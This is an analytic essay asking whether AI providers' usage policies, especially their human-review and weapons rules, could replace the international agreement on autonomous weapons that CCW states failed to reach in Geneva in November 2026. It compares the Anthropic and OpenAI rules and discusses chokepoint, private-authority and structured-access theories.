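# Provider usage policies as a substitute for international AI agreements

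## Background: what states failed to agree and what providers control

A usage policy is the part of an AI company's contract that sets out what customers may not do with its models and the conditions on other uses. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, run the most capable models and sell access to them across borders, so a rule in one of their contracts can apply to users in many countries without any government's agreement. Such rules could therefore substitute for international agreements on AI, which states have found hard to reach. The clearest recent failure came on 21 November 2026, when the 128 states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, ended their review conference in Geneva without a mandate to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons.

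### The Geneva outcome

In the Geneva talks, an autonomous weapon means one that identifies, selects and attacks a target without an operator stepping in. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) covers each kind of weapon in a separate protocol, which binds only the states that join it. The precedent usually cited is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned them before any army had used them and had 111 parties in May 2026.

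Parties to the convention have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. In 2023 they told a group of governmental experts to draw up "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", meaning a text that might or might not become law. The experts finished on 4 September 2026. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference documents, summarises the text. Under it, states should keep such weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, and be able to stop the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against automation bias, which is trusting a machine's judgement too readily. The experts could not agree on any specific prohibition. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions,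 wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour the user cannot predict. The ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but was dropped from the final text.

Decisions under the convention need consensus, so one government can stop a proposal that the other 127 support. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) points out that any deal was likely to rest on a low common denominator. Russia used the rule to object to the agenda on the first day and then block formal negotiations all week, and the conference never adopted its agenda or rules of procedure. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, cites Politico's account that Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, and that delegates continued in informal sessions to get round the veto.

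Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) asked for a new binding protocol on autonomous weapons, with a draft ready in 2027. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the ICRC wanted binding rules within a year. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist, a legal news service. Russia disagreed, saying that international humanitarian law, the existing law on conduct in war, already governs these weapons.

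The United States preferred a non-binding text. It argued in its working paper that states can revise such a text as the technology changes and apply it at once, without waiting for ratifications. It also argued that autonomy used well may reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody has shown that new legal limits are necessary. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, while France wanted a hybrid with binding and non-binding parts.

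The proposals and the result, as 日本時事新聞 set them side by side, were these:

| Proposal or decision | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven-state bloc | A new protocol | Draft to the 2027 meeting of parties | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft to the 2028 meeting of parties | 15 a year |
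| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal nature | Report to the 2028 meeting of parties | 10 a year |

The adopted mandate moves the experts from listing elements to drafting the instrument itself, which is a small advance, but it does not use the word "negotiate". In 2028 the experts are to recommend the text's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. They too work by consensus, so the states that prevented a treaty mandate in November can also block a recommendation for a binding protocol. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

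On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, had voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a draft resolution calling on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The treaty's supporters have a large majority but lack the consent of several leading military powers. A protocol would have bound those powers only if they chose to join, so even a complete success for the seven states could have left the largest arsenals outside the rules. Any substitute should be compared with that sort of treaty rather than an ideal one.

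A disagreement about how much the human has to do underlies the dispute over legal form. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from the third day of the conference, calls for "meaningful human control" over the use of force, a phrase that many states also use. US policy calls for appropriate human judgment, a looser standard under which people set the conditions of an attack but need not approve each action. Outside the military, the general term is human oversight, which means a requirement that a person reviews, can change or can stop what an AI system recommends or does. This requirement can apply to lenders and hospitals as well as armies.

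### Other international instruments

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the closest thing to a general treaty on AI. It binds the states that ratify it, but it excludes national defence and lets each state choose whether to apply its obligations to private companies directly or address their conduct by other measures. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, is a forum where governments and others exchange views, and it has no power to make rules. The United States launched a Political Declaration on military AI in 2023 and described it to the UN a year later as a foundation for international dialogue. Its ten measures apply across all military uses, but none is legally binding. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Washington did not want a formal treaty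 because it feared one would hobble useful, even life-saving, applications in the countries that complied. Neither the convention nor the declaration creates a binding rule that a person must oversee the use of force.

### How access to a model works

A provider is a company that runs an AI model and sells or gives access to it, and a frontier provider is one whose models are among the most capable of the moment. The model itself is a very large set of numbers, its parameters. Frontier providers generally keep their best models' parameters on computers that they or their cloud partners control, and customers send in requests and get answers back. (Open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone with suitable hardware to run, fall outside this arrangement.)

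Suppose a software firm sells city governments a tool for ranking applications for housing benefit. The firm opens an account with a provider, accepts the terms and receives a secret key. Whenever a caseworker opens a file, the firm's software sends the applicant's details and the key to the provider's API, the interface through which outside software reaches the model. The provider's computers check the key, run the model, return a score or a summary, and charge the account. The firm and the city are both deployers, meaning people or organisations that use the model in their own products or decisions. The applicant, whose rent may depend on the answer, has no account or contract with the provider and may well not know that a model was involved.

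The chain is often longer than this. Many large organisations get their models through a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which hosts the model and bills for it. The cloud company may hold the customer's name, payment details and traffic, and how much of that reaches the provider depends on the deal between the two. Other organisations go through a reseller, who serves many customers from one account, so the provider may not see that the account has thousands of users.

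The provider's contract binds whoever accepts it. To reach anyone further down the chain, the provider must require its customer to pass the same conditions on. If the city ignores a condition that a caseworker must review each ranking, the provider's claim is first against the software firm, which may know no more than the provider about what the city does in practice.

An identity check takes place before the customer gets access. The provider, or the cloud company on its behalf, verifies who the customer is and sometimes what the customer intends. This is commonly called know-your-customer, or KYC, after the practice in banking. In the example, the check would confirm that the software firm exists and is what it claims to be. It would reveal nothing about the city unless somebody asked the firm for its client list.

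A ban is the last step in account-level enforcement, after warnings, limits and suspension. The provider closes the account and revokes its access key, and requests then fail almost at once, wherever in the world the customer is. Few treaties have an enforcement measure this quick. A ban is also imprecise, because the customer's product stops working for every city that bought it, including those that followed the rules. An offender may also be able to return under another name or move to a rival provider.

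Only some of the systems the diplomats in Geneva were arguing about depend on this chain. Software that suggests targets to a headquarters may well call a model on a provider's servers, but a drone that has to choose a target after jamming has cut its radio link must carry its own software. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told NPR that some autonomous weapons are easy for criminal groups as well as states to buy or even build. Provider rules seem likely to matter more for the analysis and planning before an attack, and for civilian decisions like the housing example, than for the weapon itself.

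### What a substitute would have to do

A treaty is meant to cover the relevant actors, detect breaches, punish them, last even when compliance is burdensome, and be accepted as legitimate. Provider rules would need to do all five to replace a treaty, though actual treaties do some of these better than others.

Coverage is a weak point of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) because states choose which of its protocols to join. A provider's terms apply to all its customers, including those in countries that voted against a treaty, but not to other providers' customers.

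Treaties vary widely in how breaches are detected. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a standing body of inspectors who visit chemical plants, while the CCW has no inspectorate, so evidence of a breach has to come from the battlefield, intelligence services or journalists. A provider starts with an advantage over inspectors because requests run through computers it controls or has access to, although its cloud and privacy agreements determine what it can look at. However, these requests record only what users asked the model, and a provider enforcing a rule on human oversight needs to know what they did with the answer.

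Most punishment for breaking a treaty comes from other states, through sanctions or retaliation, and from national courts, and it tends to be slow. A provider can act against a customer the same day. But apart from suing for damages, the most a provider can do is stop serving the customer, and how much that hurts depends on what else the customer can buy.

Usage policies are also much easier to change than treaties are to leave. Under the CCW, a state that wants to leave must give a year's notice, and if it is at war when the year runs out, it stays bound until the fighting ends. The drafters evidently expected governments to want to leave just when the rules mattered. Such clauses don't always keep states in a treaty. In 2025, five states bordering Russia gave notice that they were leaving the 1997 convention against anti-personnel mines. But the company that wrote a usage policy can usually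 rewrite it at short notice, and it might do so because of a large contract, a competitor with looser terms or a demand from its own government.

Legitimacy concerns who gets to decide. Governments consent to the treaties they join, and even the five states that lost the October vote could take part in it. A provider's customers accept its rules, though they may do so just by clicking, and the applicant for housing benefit has no say in them. One can argue that, given what happened in Geneva, a company's rule is better than no rule. The strength of that argument probably depends on whether most governments already support the rule or the company devised it alone.

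Three positions on provider rules differ over this list. People who think the rules can do the work of a treaty emphasize coverage, detection and punishment. They see access to the best models as a chokepoint, because many activities need it and the few companies that supply it can set conditions on its use. Others think companies should not set such rules, mainly because they doubt the legitimacy of the arrangement, and they would object even if enforcement worked perfectly. A third group would use provider rules only to help enforce the law. They accept that providers are well placed to spot some violations and cut off the violators, but doubt that the rules will last or have authority without a legal duty behind them.

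## What provider policies say about human oversight

Anthropic's current usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026 and OpenAI's on 20 November, in the week of the Geneva conference. Both companies require customers to have a person review certain decisions that a model helps make. They differ on how much the reviewer must do, and both reserve the right to give governments different terms.

### Anthropic's requirements

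Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits input to its Claude models, including people who reach Claude through a cloud company or reseller and end users of products built on it. In the housing-benefit example, the policy would nominally cover the city and its caseworkers, even if neither had ever made an agreement with Anthropic.

Anthropic's oversight rules apply to recommendations in eleven areas: legal advice, medicine, personal finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits and services, and legal status and adjudication (such as asylum claims or arbitrations). Employment includes ranking job applicants and setting shifts, and education includes grading an exam that decides who graduates, unless the exam is multiple choice.

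A qualified person with the authority to change such a recommendation must review it "meaningfully" before anyone receives it as advice or acts on it. Reviewers must have enough training or experience in the field to judge the model's output, and a licence if the law requires one for the work. The reviewer remains responsible for what the customer delivers or decides. The customer must also tell the person who receives the advice, or who is the subject of the decision, that AI helped to produce it, but does not have to name Claude. Anthropic does not define "meaningfully", set a minimum time for a review or require customers to keep a record of one.

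These rules don't apply to general information, internal drafts and summaries that don't include the recommendation itself, carrying out a decision a person has already made, or applying a fixed formula where the model exercises no judgement about the individual. Where the law allows, Anthropic also waives the requirement for a reviewer for four kinds of wholly favourable decision: paying an insurance claim, approving coverage for care a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare service, and granting or continuing a public benefit. Approval with conditions, or for a reduced amount, does not count as wholly favourable. A company that uses Claude to accept a tenant or approve a mortgage still needs a reviewer. This may be because accepting one tenant usually means turning down another, although that reasoning doesn't really apply to mortgages.

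Anthropic added rules this year for hardware that acts on Claude's output without a person approving the action. They cover equipment that can do any of six things:

- move through space that people share
- apply force that could injure someone
- control hazardous energy or materials
- act on the human body
- control safety systems such as fire suppression
- run industrial processes where a fault could hurt workers or the public

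A qualified individual must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state when that individual steps in or when it loses its connection to Anthropic. Any limits on speed, force or dose must be enforced by the equipment or a separate controller, so that a bad output from the model cannot override them. The person watching a robot arm does not have to approve its movements, but Anthropic does require a reviewer to approve decisions about people, such as a loan refusal, in advance.

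Some uses are banned however closely a person supervises them. Anthropic bans work on weapons, including software for targeting, fire control or engagement, and bans fitting weapons to drones. It also bans using Claude to "make or suggest" decisions in law enforcement and criminal justice, such as whom to investigate or release early. Because the ban covers suggestions, a detective who asks Claude whether to arrest someone violates the policy even if the detective reviews the recommendation before acting. Police and courts may still use Claude for legal research.

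### How Anthropic's scope has changed

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, counts five versions of the policy since September 2023. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect that June, already contained the basic rule. It required a qualified professional to review advice and decisions in seven areas: law, healthcare, insurance, finance, employment and housing, academic testing and admissions, and automatically published media content. It also required customers to disclose their use of AI, but only to their own "customers or end users". In the housing example, those would be the city and its caseworkers, so the applicant might not have been told about the AI. The 2026 wording requires that the applicant be told.

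In August 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) limited the high-risk requirements to consumer-facing outputs and excluded dealings between businesses. This was awkward for cases such as an employer using Claude to set its workers' shifts, where the output was not consumer-facing but the decision plainly affected individuals. The 2026 version drops the consumer test and applies the requirements when a customer uses Claude for a recommendation in one of the listed areas, which include shift-setting. The requirements still do not cover business operations that neither advise nor decide about a specific individual.

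Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules. *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026), a guide for German product teams, reports the company's position that the high-risk duties have not changed. That position is hard to reconcile with the wording, at least for an employer who had relied on the 2025 announcement. Cornelißen adds that a client or a legal department can hold a product team to a rule once it is explicit. A clarification may therefore change what customers do even if Anthropic enforces nothing new.

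In other places Anthropic has narrowed its rules. It has removed automatically published media content from the high-risk list, as Rijo notes, so publishers no longer need a reviewer for it. In 2024 Anthropic barred every official law enforcement application except back-office work and some analysis, such as searches for missing people, whereas the current ban depends on what the user does with Claude. The weapons clause is also more specific and now names targeting and fire-control software. The 2024 text covered weapons and other systems designed to harm people but did not mention that software.

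### OpenAI's requirements

Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), customers may not automate high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review. High-stakes actions are those that materially affect someone's rights, safety, access to essential services, or other important interests. Most of the twelve areas OpenAI gives as examples overlap with Anthropic's eleven, but OpenAI also names critical infrastructure, the safety components of products, and national security, intelligence and law enforcement.

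The October 2025 text of OpenAI's *Usage policies* referred to high-stakes "decisions". The later wording, "actions", also covers transactions and submissions. OpenAI probably made the change because customers increasingly use models as agents, which carry out tasks on their own and can move money or file a form without anybody making a decision in the ordinary sense.

OpenAI's rule is broader than Anthropic's and much less specific. It does not say who should do the review, what they need to know or whether they must be able to change the result, and it does not generally require customers to tell the person affected. Customers who want to comply therefore have to guess how much review is enough, while those who don't can claim that a quick glance is sufficient. A separate clause requires "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional" when a product gives tailored advice that needs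 a licence.

OpenAI must review and approve national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses. It once vetted applications far more widely. Its changelog shows that in October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval, and that about two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register their applications and turned to monitoring for violations. Monitoring is presumably cheaper, but advance approval lets the company ask, before a system is running, how people will be involved.

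OpenAI's changelog has fourteen entries since February 2021, and they can be uninformative. The entry for January 2024, when OpenAI removed a blanket ban on military use, describes the revision as making the policies clearer. This autumn OpenAI published its changes 30 days before they took effect and Anthropic published its changes 35 days before, whereas a country must give a year's notice to leave the weapons convention.

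### Other providers

Kevin Klyman, a researcher at Stanford, compared the policies of 30 developers in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) and found 127 distinct restrictions, so developers had clearly not settled on a common code. He also found that they rarely disclosed how they enforced their policies. The count is now out of date because companies keep rewriting their policies. Several large American providers do, however, have broadly similar rules on decisions about individuals.

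Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* bars automated decisions made without human supervision in high-risk domains, such as employment, housing and insurance, if they have a material detrimental effect on individual rights. An earlier version listed automated decisions in areas like finance and law as prohibited uses, with no exception for decisions made under human supervision. The July 2025 version of Microsoft's *AI Code of Conduct* requires "appropriate human oversight" of applications that may have a consequential impact on, for example, someone's legal or financial position.

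| Provider | What needs a human | What the human has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Recommendations in eleven areas, apart from some wholly favourable ones | Review each one in advance, with the competence to judge it and the authority to change it |
| OpenAI | High-stakes actions that materially affect a person, with twelve areas as examples | Review, not further defined |
| Google | Automated decisions that materially harm individual rights in high-risk domains | Supervise |
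| Microsoft | Decisions or actions with a consequential impact on an individual | Exercise "appropriate" oversight |

Supervision and oversight could require much less than review. A manager who watches a system's error rate and samples a few files each week is supervising it, even though nobody has looked at most of the cases. Google and Microsoft might accept that arrangement, but Anthropic's rule excludes it because a qualified person has to look at each recommendation before it takes effect.

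### An insurer refuses a claim

Suppose a health insurer builds a claims tool on one of these models, and a patient asks the insurer to pay for a knee operation. The model recommends refusing the claim because the patient's notes do not show that they tried physiotherapy first.

When an insurer uses AI to recommend refusing a patient's claim, Anthropic's policy requires someone who can evaluate the reasoning behind the recommendation to review it before the insurer sends the refusal. The reviewer must be free to overturn the recommendation, and the insurer must tell the patient that AI played a part. Review by a clerk who has no training in such claims and can only press "confirm" does not meet the requirement, because the clerk lacks both the competence and the authority.

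Small changes in the facts can change whether the insurer needs a human reviewer. If the model recommends paying in full, the insurer can pay without one where the law permits. If it recommends paying 60 per cent, the insurer needs a reviewer. If the model only summarises the file and an employee reaches a conclusion independently, the requirement doesn't apply, because the model has made no recommendation. If the patient's cover had lapsed before the operation and the model only applies the rule excluding lapsed cover, the insurer can send the refusal without anybody reading it. An insurer that wants to save on reviewers therefore has a reason to describe its model as a summariser or a rule engine. A summary that lists only the grounds for refusal comes close to being a recommendation, and Anthropic's examples don't settle where a summary becomes a recommendation.

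OpenAI's policy also requires a human to review the refusal, since insurance is one of its named areas and the patient has a great deal at stake. But the policy does not require the reviewer to be competent in medicine or claims, or the insurer to tell the patient about the AI. Read literally, the policy also requires human review when the insurer automatically approves payment for an operation, because approval materially affects the patient's interests too. OpenAI seems unlikely to close an account over unreviewed approvals, however.

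### Two standards for the use of force

The Geneva dispute over how much a human has to do also arises in the companies' rules on weapons. Under its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, which the new usage policies incorporate, OpenAI will not support systems that identify, select and engage targets autonomously without appropriate human authorisation and limits set by people. However, appropriate judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". People have to make informed decisions about the conditions of deployment, including the type of target, the duration and the area. This is essentially the US standard, and the Geneva experts' September text contains much the same limits.

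OpenAI warns in its principles that human review can be a formality, because reviewers may defer to a system, lack the time to assess it or be unable to understand it. It commits to considering whether people can exercise real judgement in practice. It applies heightened scrutiny to targeting but does not rule it out.

Anthropic's general policy bans weapons work altogether, so it sets no standard for human control of weapons. Its ban on targeting software applies even if a soldier approves every shot, and in this respect the policy goes further than the two bans the ICRC proposed in Geneva.

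An army might want software to find and attack radar vehicles inside a 20-kilometre square for two hours, after a commander has set those limits. OpenAI could approve the project under its principles, but a customer on Anthropic's general terms could not use Claude to write the code. The ICRC's proposed bans might not cover the weapon if it behaved predictably, though the crews inside the vehicles would make it harder to argue that it does not target people.

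The two companies differ in a similar way on policing. OpenAI's principles rule out an automated finding that a person meets the legal standard for arrest, but an approved police force could use a model's suggestion to inform an officer who then makes that judgement. Anthropic's general policy also forbids using a model to make such a suggestion.

This comparison may exaggerate the difference between the companies. OpenAI's general policy also bans developing, procuring and using weapons. Its principles cover what it might allow an approved government partner, whereas Anthropic's ban applies to customers in general. A fair comparison would set OpenAI's principles beside Anthropic's terms for governments, which are not in Anthropic's general policy.

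### Exceptions for governments

Anthropic may sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adapt its restrictions to the customer's public mission and legal authority, if it judges the contract's restrictions and safeguards adequate to mitigate the potential harms. The clause allowing this had the same wording in June 2024. It sets no minimum restrictions for government contracts, so as written it would let Anthropic relax the weapons ban, the law enforcement ban or the reviewer requirement.

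OpenAI can grant exceptions case by case to specific partners, who need not be governments, and may attach written terms. Unlike Anthropic, it publishes minimum requirements for all national security and law enforcement customers. They must preserve human judgement and accountability over high-stakes decisions, including the use of force, and may not use its models for mass domestic surveillance or to evade legal oversight. As written, Anthropic's policy has the stricter general rule on targeting, although OpenAI's sets a clearer limit on what exceptions can allow.

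How firm that limit is depends on what OpenAI accepts as "appropriate". The company expects its decisions to form a body of precedent, like the common law, but commits only to sharing them internally, so outsiders would have trouble telling whether it had treated two governments alike. A state that joins a treaty with a reservation normally has to notify the other parties, but neither provider's policy requires the company to publish the terms it gives a government, such as those in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

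## The view that provider rules can do a treaty's work

People who think provider rules can do a treaty's work argue mainly that providers can enforce them. A provider can require human review without any government's vote, as long as customers will accept the contract and the provider can cut off those who break it.

### The argument from control of access

The main argument has five steps:

1. Many of the uses that worry governments need one of the most capable models, or work much better with one.
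2. A handful of companies run those models on computers they control, and sell only the answers.
3. Each such use therefore depends on requests that one of these companies can refuse.
4. A company's general terms apply wherever it sells, so they reach users in states that rejected an agreement.
5. The company can tighten its terms in weeks and close an offender's account the same day, without going to court or asking a foreign government.

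Suppose an immigration ministry, in a country that has joined no AI treaty, buys a tool from a contractor that recommends which asylum claims to refuse. The tool runs on Claude, so Anthropic's policy requires a competent person to review each recommendation, unless the ministry has negotiated an exception. If Anthropic learns that the ministry is issuing refusals without this review, it can revoke the contractor's API key the same day. A treaty would bind the ministry only if its government had joined, and another state would then have to be willing to complain.

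The first premise is the most likely to fail. If the ministry can get nearly the same recommendations from a model it downloads for free, revoking its access key delays it by a few weeks of engineering work.

Supporters also argue that companies have more detailed information about their own systems than governments do. In a March 2026 post, the Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, contends that this often lets companies notice AI risks sooner and act on them faster. The argument assumes that knowing a model is enough to know how people should use it. That is plausible when the rule depends on the model's error rate, as with a ban on letting it choose targets on its own, but less so for the asylum tool, where what matters is whether an official has the time and authority to disagree with the model.

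A third argument is that providers are enforcing a norm that states already share. Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) describes the need for human involvement as one of the few widely shared principles on military AI. It finds that Anthropic's refusal to support fully autonomous weapons fits this principle, although the company did not give the Geneva talks as its reason. If so, a provider would only be supplying the enforcement that diplomats could not agree on. But states agree on the principle only while it stays vague. OpenAI's principles for government work follow the US standard of appropriate judgment, which is one side of the Geneva dispute, so enforcing them worldwide would spread that side's position.

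### Chokepoint theory

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) develops a theory of how a few intermediaries can control a global activity. It describes the world economy as a set of networks made up of nodes, such as banks, and the ties between them. New members tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties, and a service often becomes more valuable as more people use it, so over time a few nodes become hubs that everyone else has to go through.

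Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks send each other payment instructions. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977, and by 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. The banks that founded it wanted something faster and safer than telex, and did not plan to create an instrument of coercion. But once nearly every bank used SWIFT, no bank could easily leave unless the others left too.

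Whoever controls a hub has two powers, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect. The panopticon effect is the ability to watch what passes through the hub, and is named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe every inmate. The chokepoint effect is the ability to shut others out. A frontier provider seems to have both powers, because requests reach its computers and it can stop answering them.

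The theory fits AI companies less well than this suggests, because Farrell and Newman attribute the powers to states. To use them, a state needs jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that let it give the hub orders. The United States and its allies had both with SWIFT. With internet communications, the United States could make companies hand over information but had no institutions for cutting other countries off. Farrell and Newman mostly treat the firms that built the hubs as tools for governments to use. Applied to AI, the theory suggests that Washington, which has jurisdiction over Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, could end up deciding how their chokepoint is used.

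Tusikov's *Chokepoints* gives firms a larger role. The book traces how a small group of companies policed counterfeit goods online through informal agreements after a US bill that would have required much the same thing failed. Supporters of provider rules have something similar in mind, but the US and other governments tacitly backed these companies. According to *Revenue Chokepoints*, a chapter on the same campaign, payment firms were especially effective because a website that loses them has trouble finding a replacement.

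AI customers may be able to switch providers more easily than banks can leave SWIFT. A bank stays with SWIFT because other banks use it, but a hospital gains little from other hospitals using the same model, and its engineers can usually connect its software to a rival's API. Farrell and Newman's theory excludes commodities that have many suppliers and need no network infrastructure. Frontier AI falls in between because it has few suppliers, but its customers are only weakly tied to any one of them. Three or four sellers can form a chokepoint if they all impose the same condition, but if one doesn't, customers who dislike the condition can switch to that seller.

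### Private authority

Political scientists use the term private authority for situations in which non-state actors set rules or standards that other actors adopt (Green and Auld, 2016, *Unbundling the Regime Complex*). Green (2014), in *Rethinking Private Authority*, distinguishes delegated authority, in which states hand a task to a private body, from entrepreneurial authority, in which private actors write their own rules and persuade others to follow them.

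Usage policies are mostly entrepreneurial, meaning that providers write them on their own initiative. No government asked Anthropic to require a reviewer for exam grades, for example. China's 2023 rules for generative AI are closer to delegation. Klyman notes that they oblige providers to warn, restrict or suspend people who use a service for illegal activities.

Green explains the rise of private authority by supply and demand. Some people want rules that governments have not provided, and a private body has the expertise to write them. Others consent to those rules because they benefit from them, and their consent turns the private body's advice into authority. The chapter *A Theory of Private Authority* treats expertise as a key source of legitimacy in contemporary politics. What states want and which institutions already exist determine whether authority is delegated by states or entrepreneurial,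 meaning that private bodies develop it without delegation. The deadlock in Geneva seems to favor the entrepreneurial kind, since governments that cannot agree on a rule are unlikely to agree on a company to enforce it.

The environmental record gives this view only partial support. Private actors have rapidly expanded their environmental rule-making without waiting for treaties, which suggests that AI companies could do something similar. But Green also found that, over fifty years, private actors had a small but steady delegated role in environmental treaties, largely helping to carry them out. Green and Auld likewise find much of the value of private rules in how they interact with public ones.

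Green's theory is also in tension with the chokepoint argument. A timber company can turn down a sustainability label and still sell timber, so its decision to accept the label's rules is evidence of consent, whereas a customer who turns down a usage policy gets no model. The harder the model is to replace, the better the provider can enforce its rules, but the weaker the customer's agreement is as evidence of consent. Some customers may accept the rules willingly, such as a bank that already worries about lawsuits over unfair loan refusals. This is much harder to believe of an army that a provider has told not to automate its targeting.

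### Structured access

*Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022), which predates ChatGPT, is the closest proposal to a design for governing by usage policy. It responded to a debate about which AI research developers should publish. The chapter argues that this question was too narrow, because a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use.

Publishing only part of the information about a model doesn't work well as a way to control its use. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the code it needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it without restriction. Shevlane argues more generally that no amount of disclosure enables only the good uses. A developer also cannot take information back or stop its recipients from passing it on.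 Keeping the model behind an API lets people use it without getting the information needed to rebuild it, so the developer can still monitor use, change the rules and withdraw access.

This requires two sorts of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. They can be part of the software, such as a filter on outputs, or they can be procedures. A developer that wants to keep a language model out of medical diagnosis could strip medical text from the training data, or vet customers and turn away anyone who plans to diagnose patients. OpenAI's early rules for GPT-3 were largely procedural. OpenAI treated keyword extraction as generally safe, prohibited spam, and judged uses such as writing social media posts case by case.

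Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around the use controls by retraining or copying the model. One way to copy a model is distillation, training a new model on the original's outputs. Shevlane suggests limiting the number of queries a customer can make, which would slow copying but might also inconvenience a large, honest customer.

All of this depends on the model staying behind the interface. Shevlane accepts that this won't work for systems such as self-driving cars, which may lose their connection. Other developers choose to release the model itself. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) describes a range of arrangements, from a service contract, which leaves the developer with most of the control, through closed and open platforms, to open release, which leaves it with very little. Of the 30 developers Klyman examined in April 2024, 12 had released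 the parameters of their main models. Many of them attached use restrictions through a copyright licence, but they can't cut off someone who breaks those restrictions by closing an account.

Shevlane anticipated the objection that structured access concentrates power in developers, and replied that open release doesn't distribute that power. It lets each person use a model as they like but gives nobody a say in how others use it. With structured access, developers could even refuse to serve governments that want AI for political repression. No treaty that needs those governments' consent could do that. Still, Shevlane does not propose leaving these decisions to companies indefinitely. The chapter suggests that governments could set standards for access, or that an independent body could host many developers' models and decide who gets what access. Shevlane thinks legal backing could make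 access decisions more legitimate and more uniform.

### Who wants this, and who only describes it

Much of the recent writing on provider rules describes the practice without recommending it, and even its advocates usually ask for state help. The Internet Governance Project comes closest to supporting the practice. It wants AI governance to develop by strengthening companies' own safety frameworks rather than through "sweeping state control". But it worries that a more accommodating competitor can undercut a company that refuses a customer, so it asks for laws that reward firms for keeping their standards and protect them from retaliation.

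Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, calls this position "frontier-provider sovereignty" and argues against it. Wang fairly presents the case for it, which is that the provider sees dangerous capabilities first and can act before they spread to customers who would not have recognised them. Wang attributes the view to Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The attribution is a little strained, because the measures Wang cites from Amodei's essays include transparency legislation and export controls on chips, which only governments can enact. These measures are also mostly about which models should be released, whereas the reviewer requirement is about how a customer treats a person. Wang would let providers keep a strong say over releases but give the final decision on a particular action to the organisation that is accountable for it.

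In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) uses "regulation by contract" for the US government's practice of setting the rules for military AI in deals with individual vendors, though the phrase can be mistaken for a name for provider rules. Tillipman calls the practice "profoundly inadequate". Such deals bind only the parties that sign them and lack the public deliberation behind a statute. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) applies the same phrase to the government's power as a buyer. Supporters of provider rules can still draw on Tillipman's point that legal remedies tend to arrive after the damage, whereas technical controls run by the vendor may be able to stop misuse as it happens.

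Other scholars observe that provider terms already govern much of AI use, and regard this as a problem or at best a stopgap. In *Private Ordering and Generative AI*, Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues (2024) studied the terms of generative AI services in early 2023 and concluded that such terms might be the most relevant form of governance until new laws applied. They wanted lawmakers to correct the imbalance of power between providers and users. Klyman calls usage policies an early example of self-regulation with a significant effect on the market, but finds them hard to enforce. A 2026 commentary from the University of Oxford presents Anthropic's limits on military use as an attempt to fill a gap that institutions had left. Their work is good evidence that provider rules matter, but it can't be counted as supporting the view that such rules could replace a treaty.

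### What would have to be true

For provider rules to do a treaty's work, four things would have to hold, at least roughly:

- Providers can see breaches, including a skipped review that leaves no trace in the requests.
- Providers hold firm against large customers, including governments. A rule that gives way to the biggest buyers would exempt many of the users that a treaty is most needed for.
- Providers act alike. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) observes that a buyer who dislikes one contract can look for another, as the Pentagon did when it turned from Anthropic to OpenAI. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that even an agreement among the leading laboratories would not bind them, though one company could publish its own commitments and give outsiders a standard for judging the rest.
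- Leakage is low. Leakage is the share of forbidden use that moves to a model or supplier outside the rule instead of stopping.

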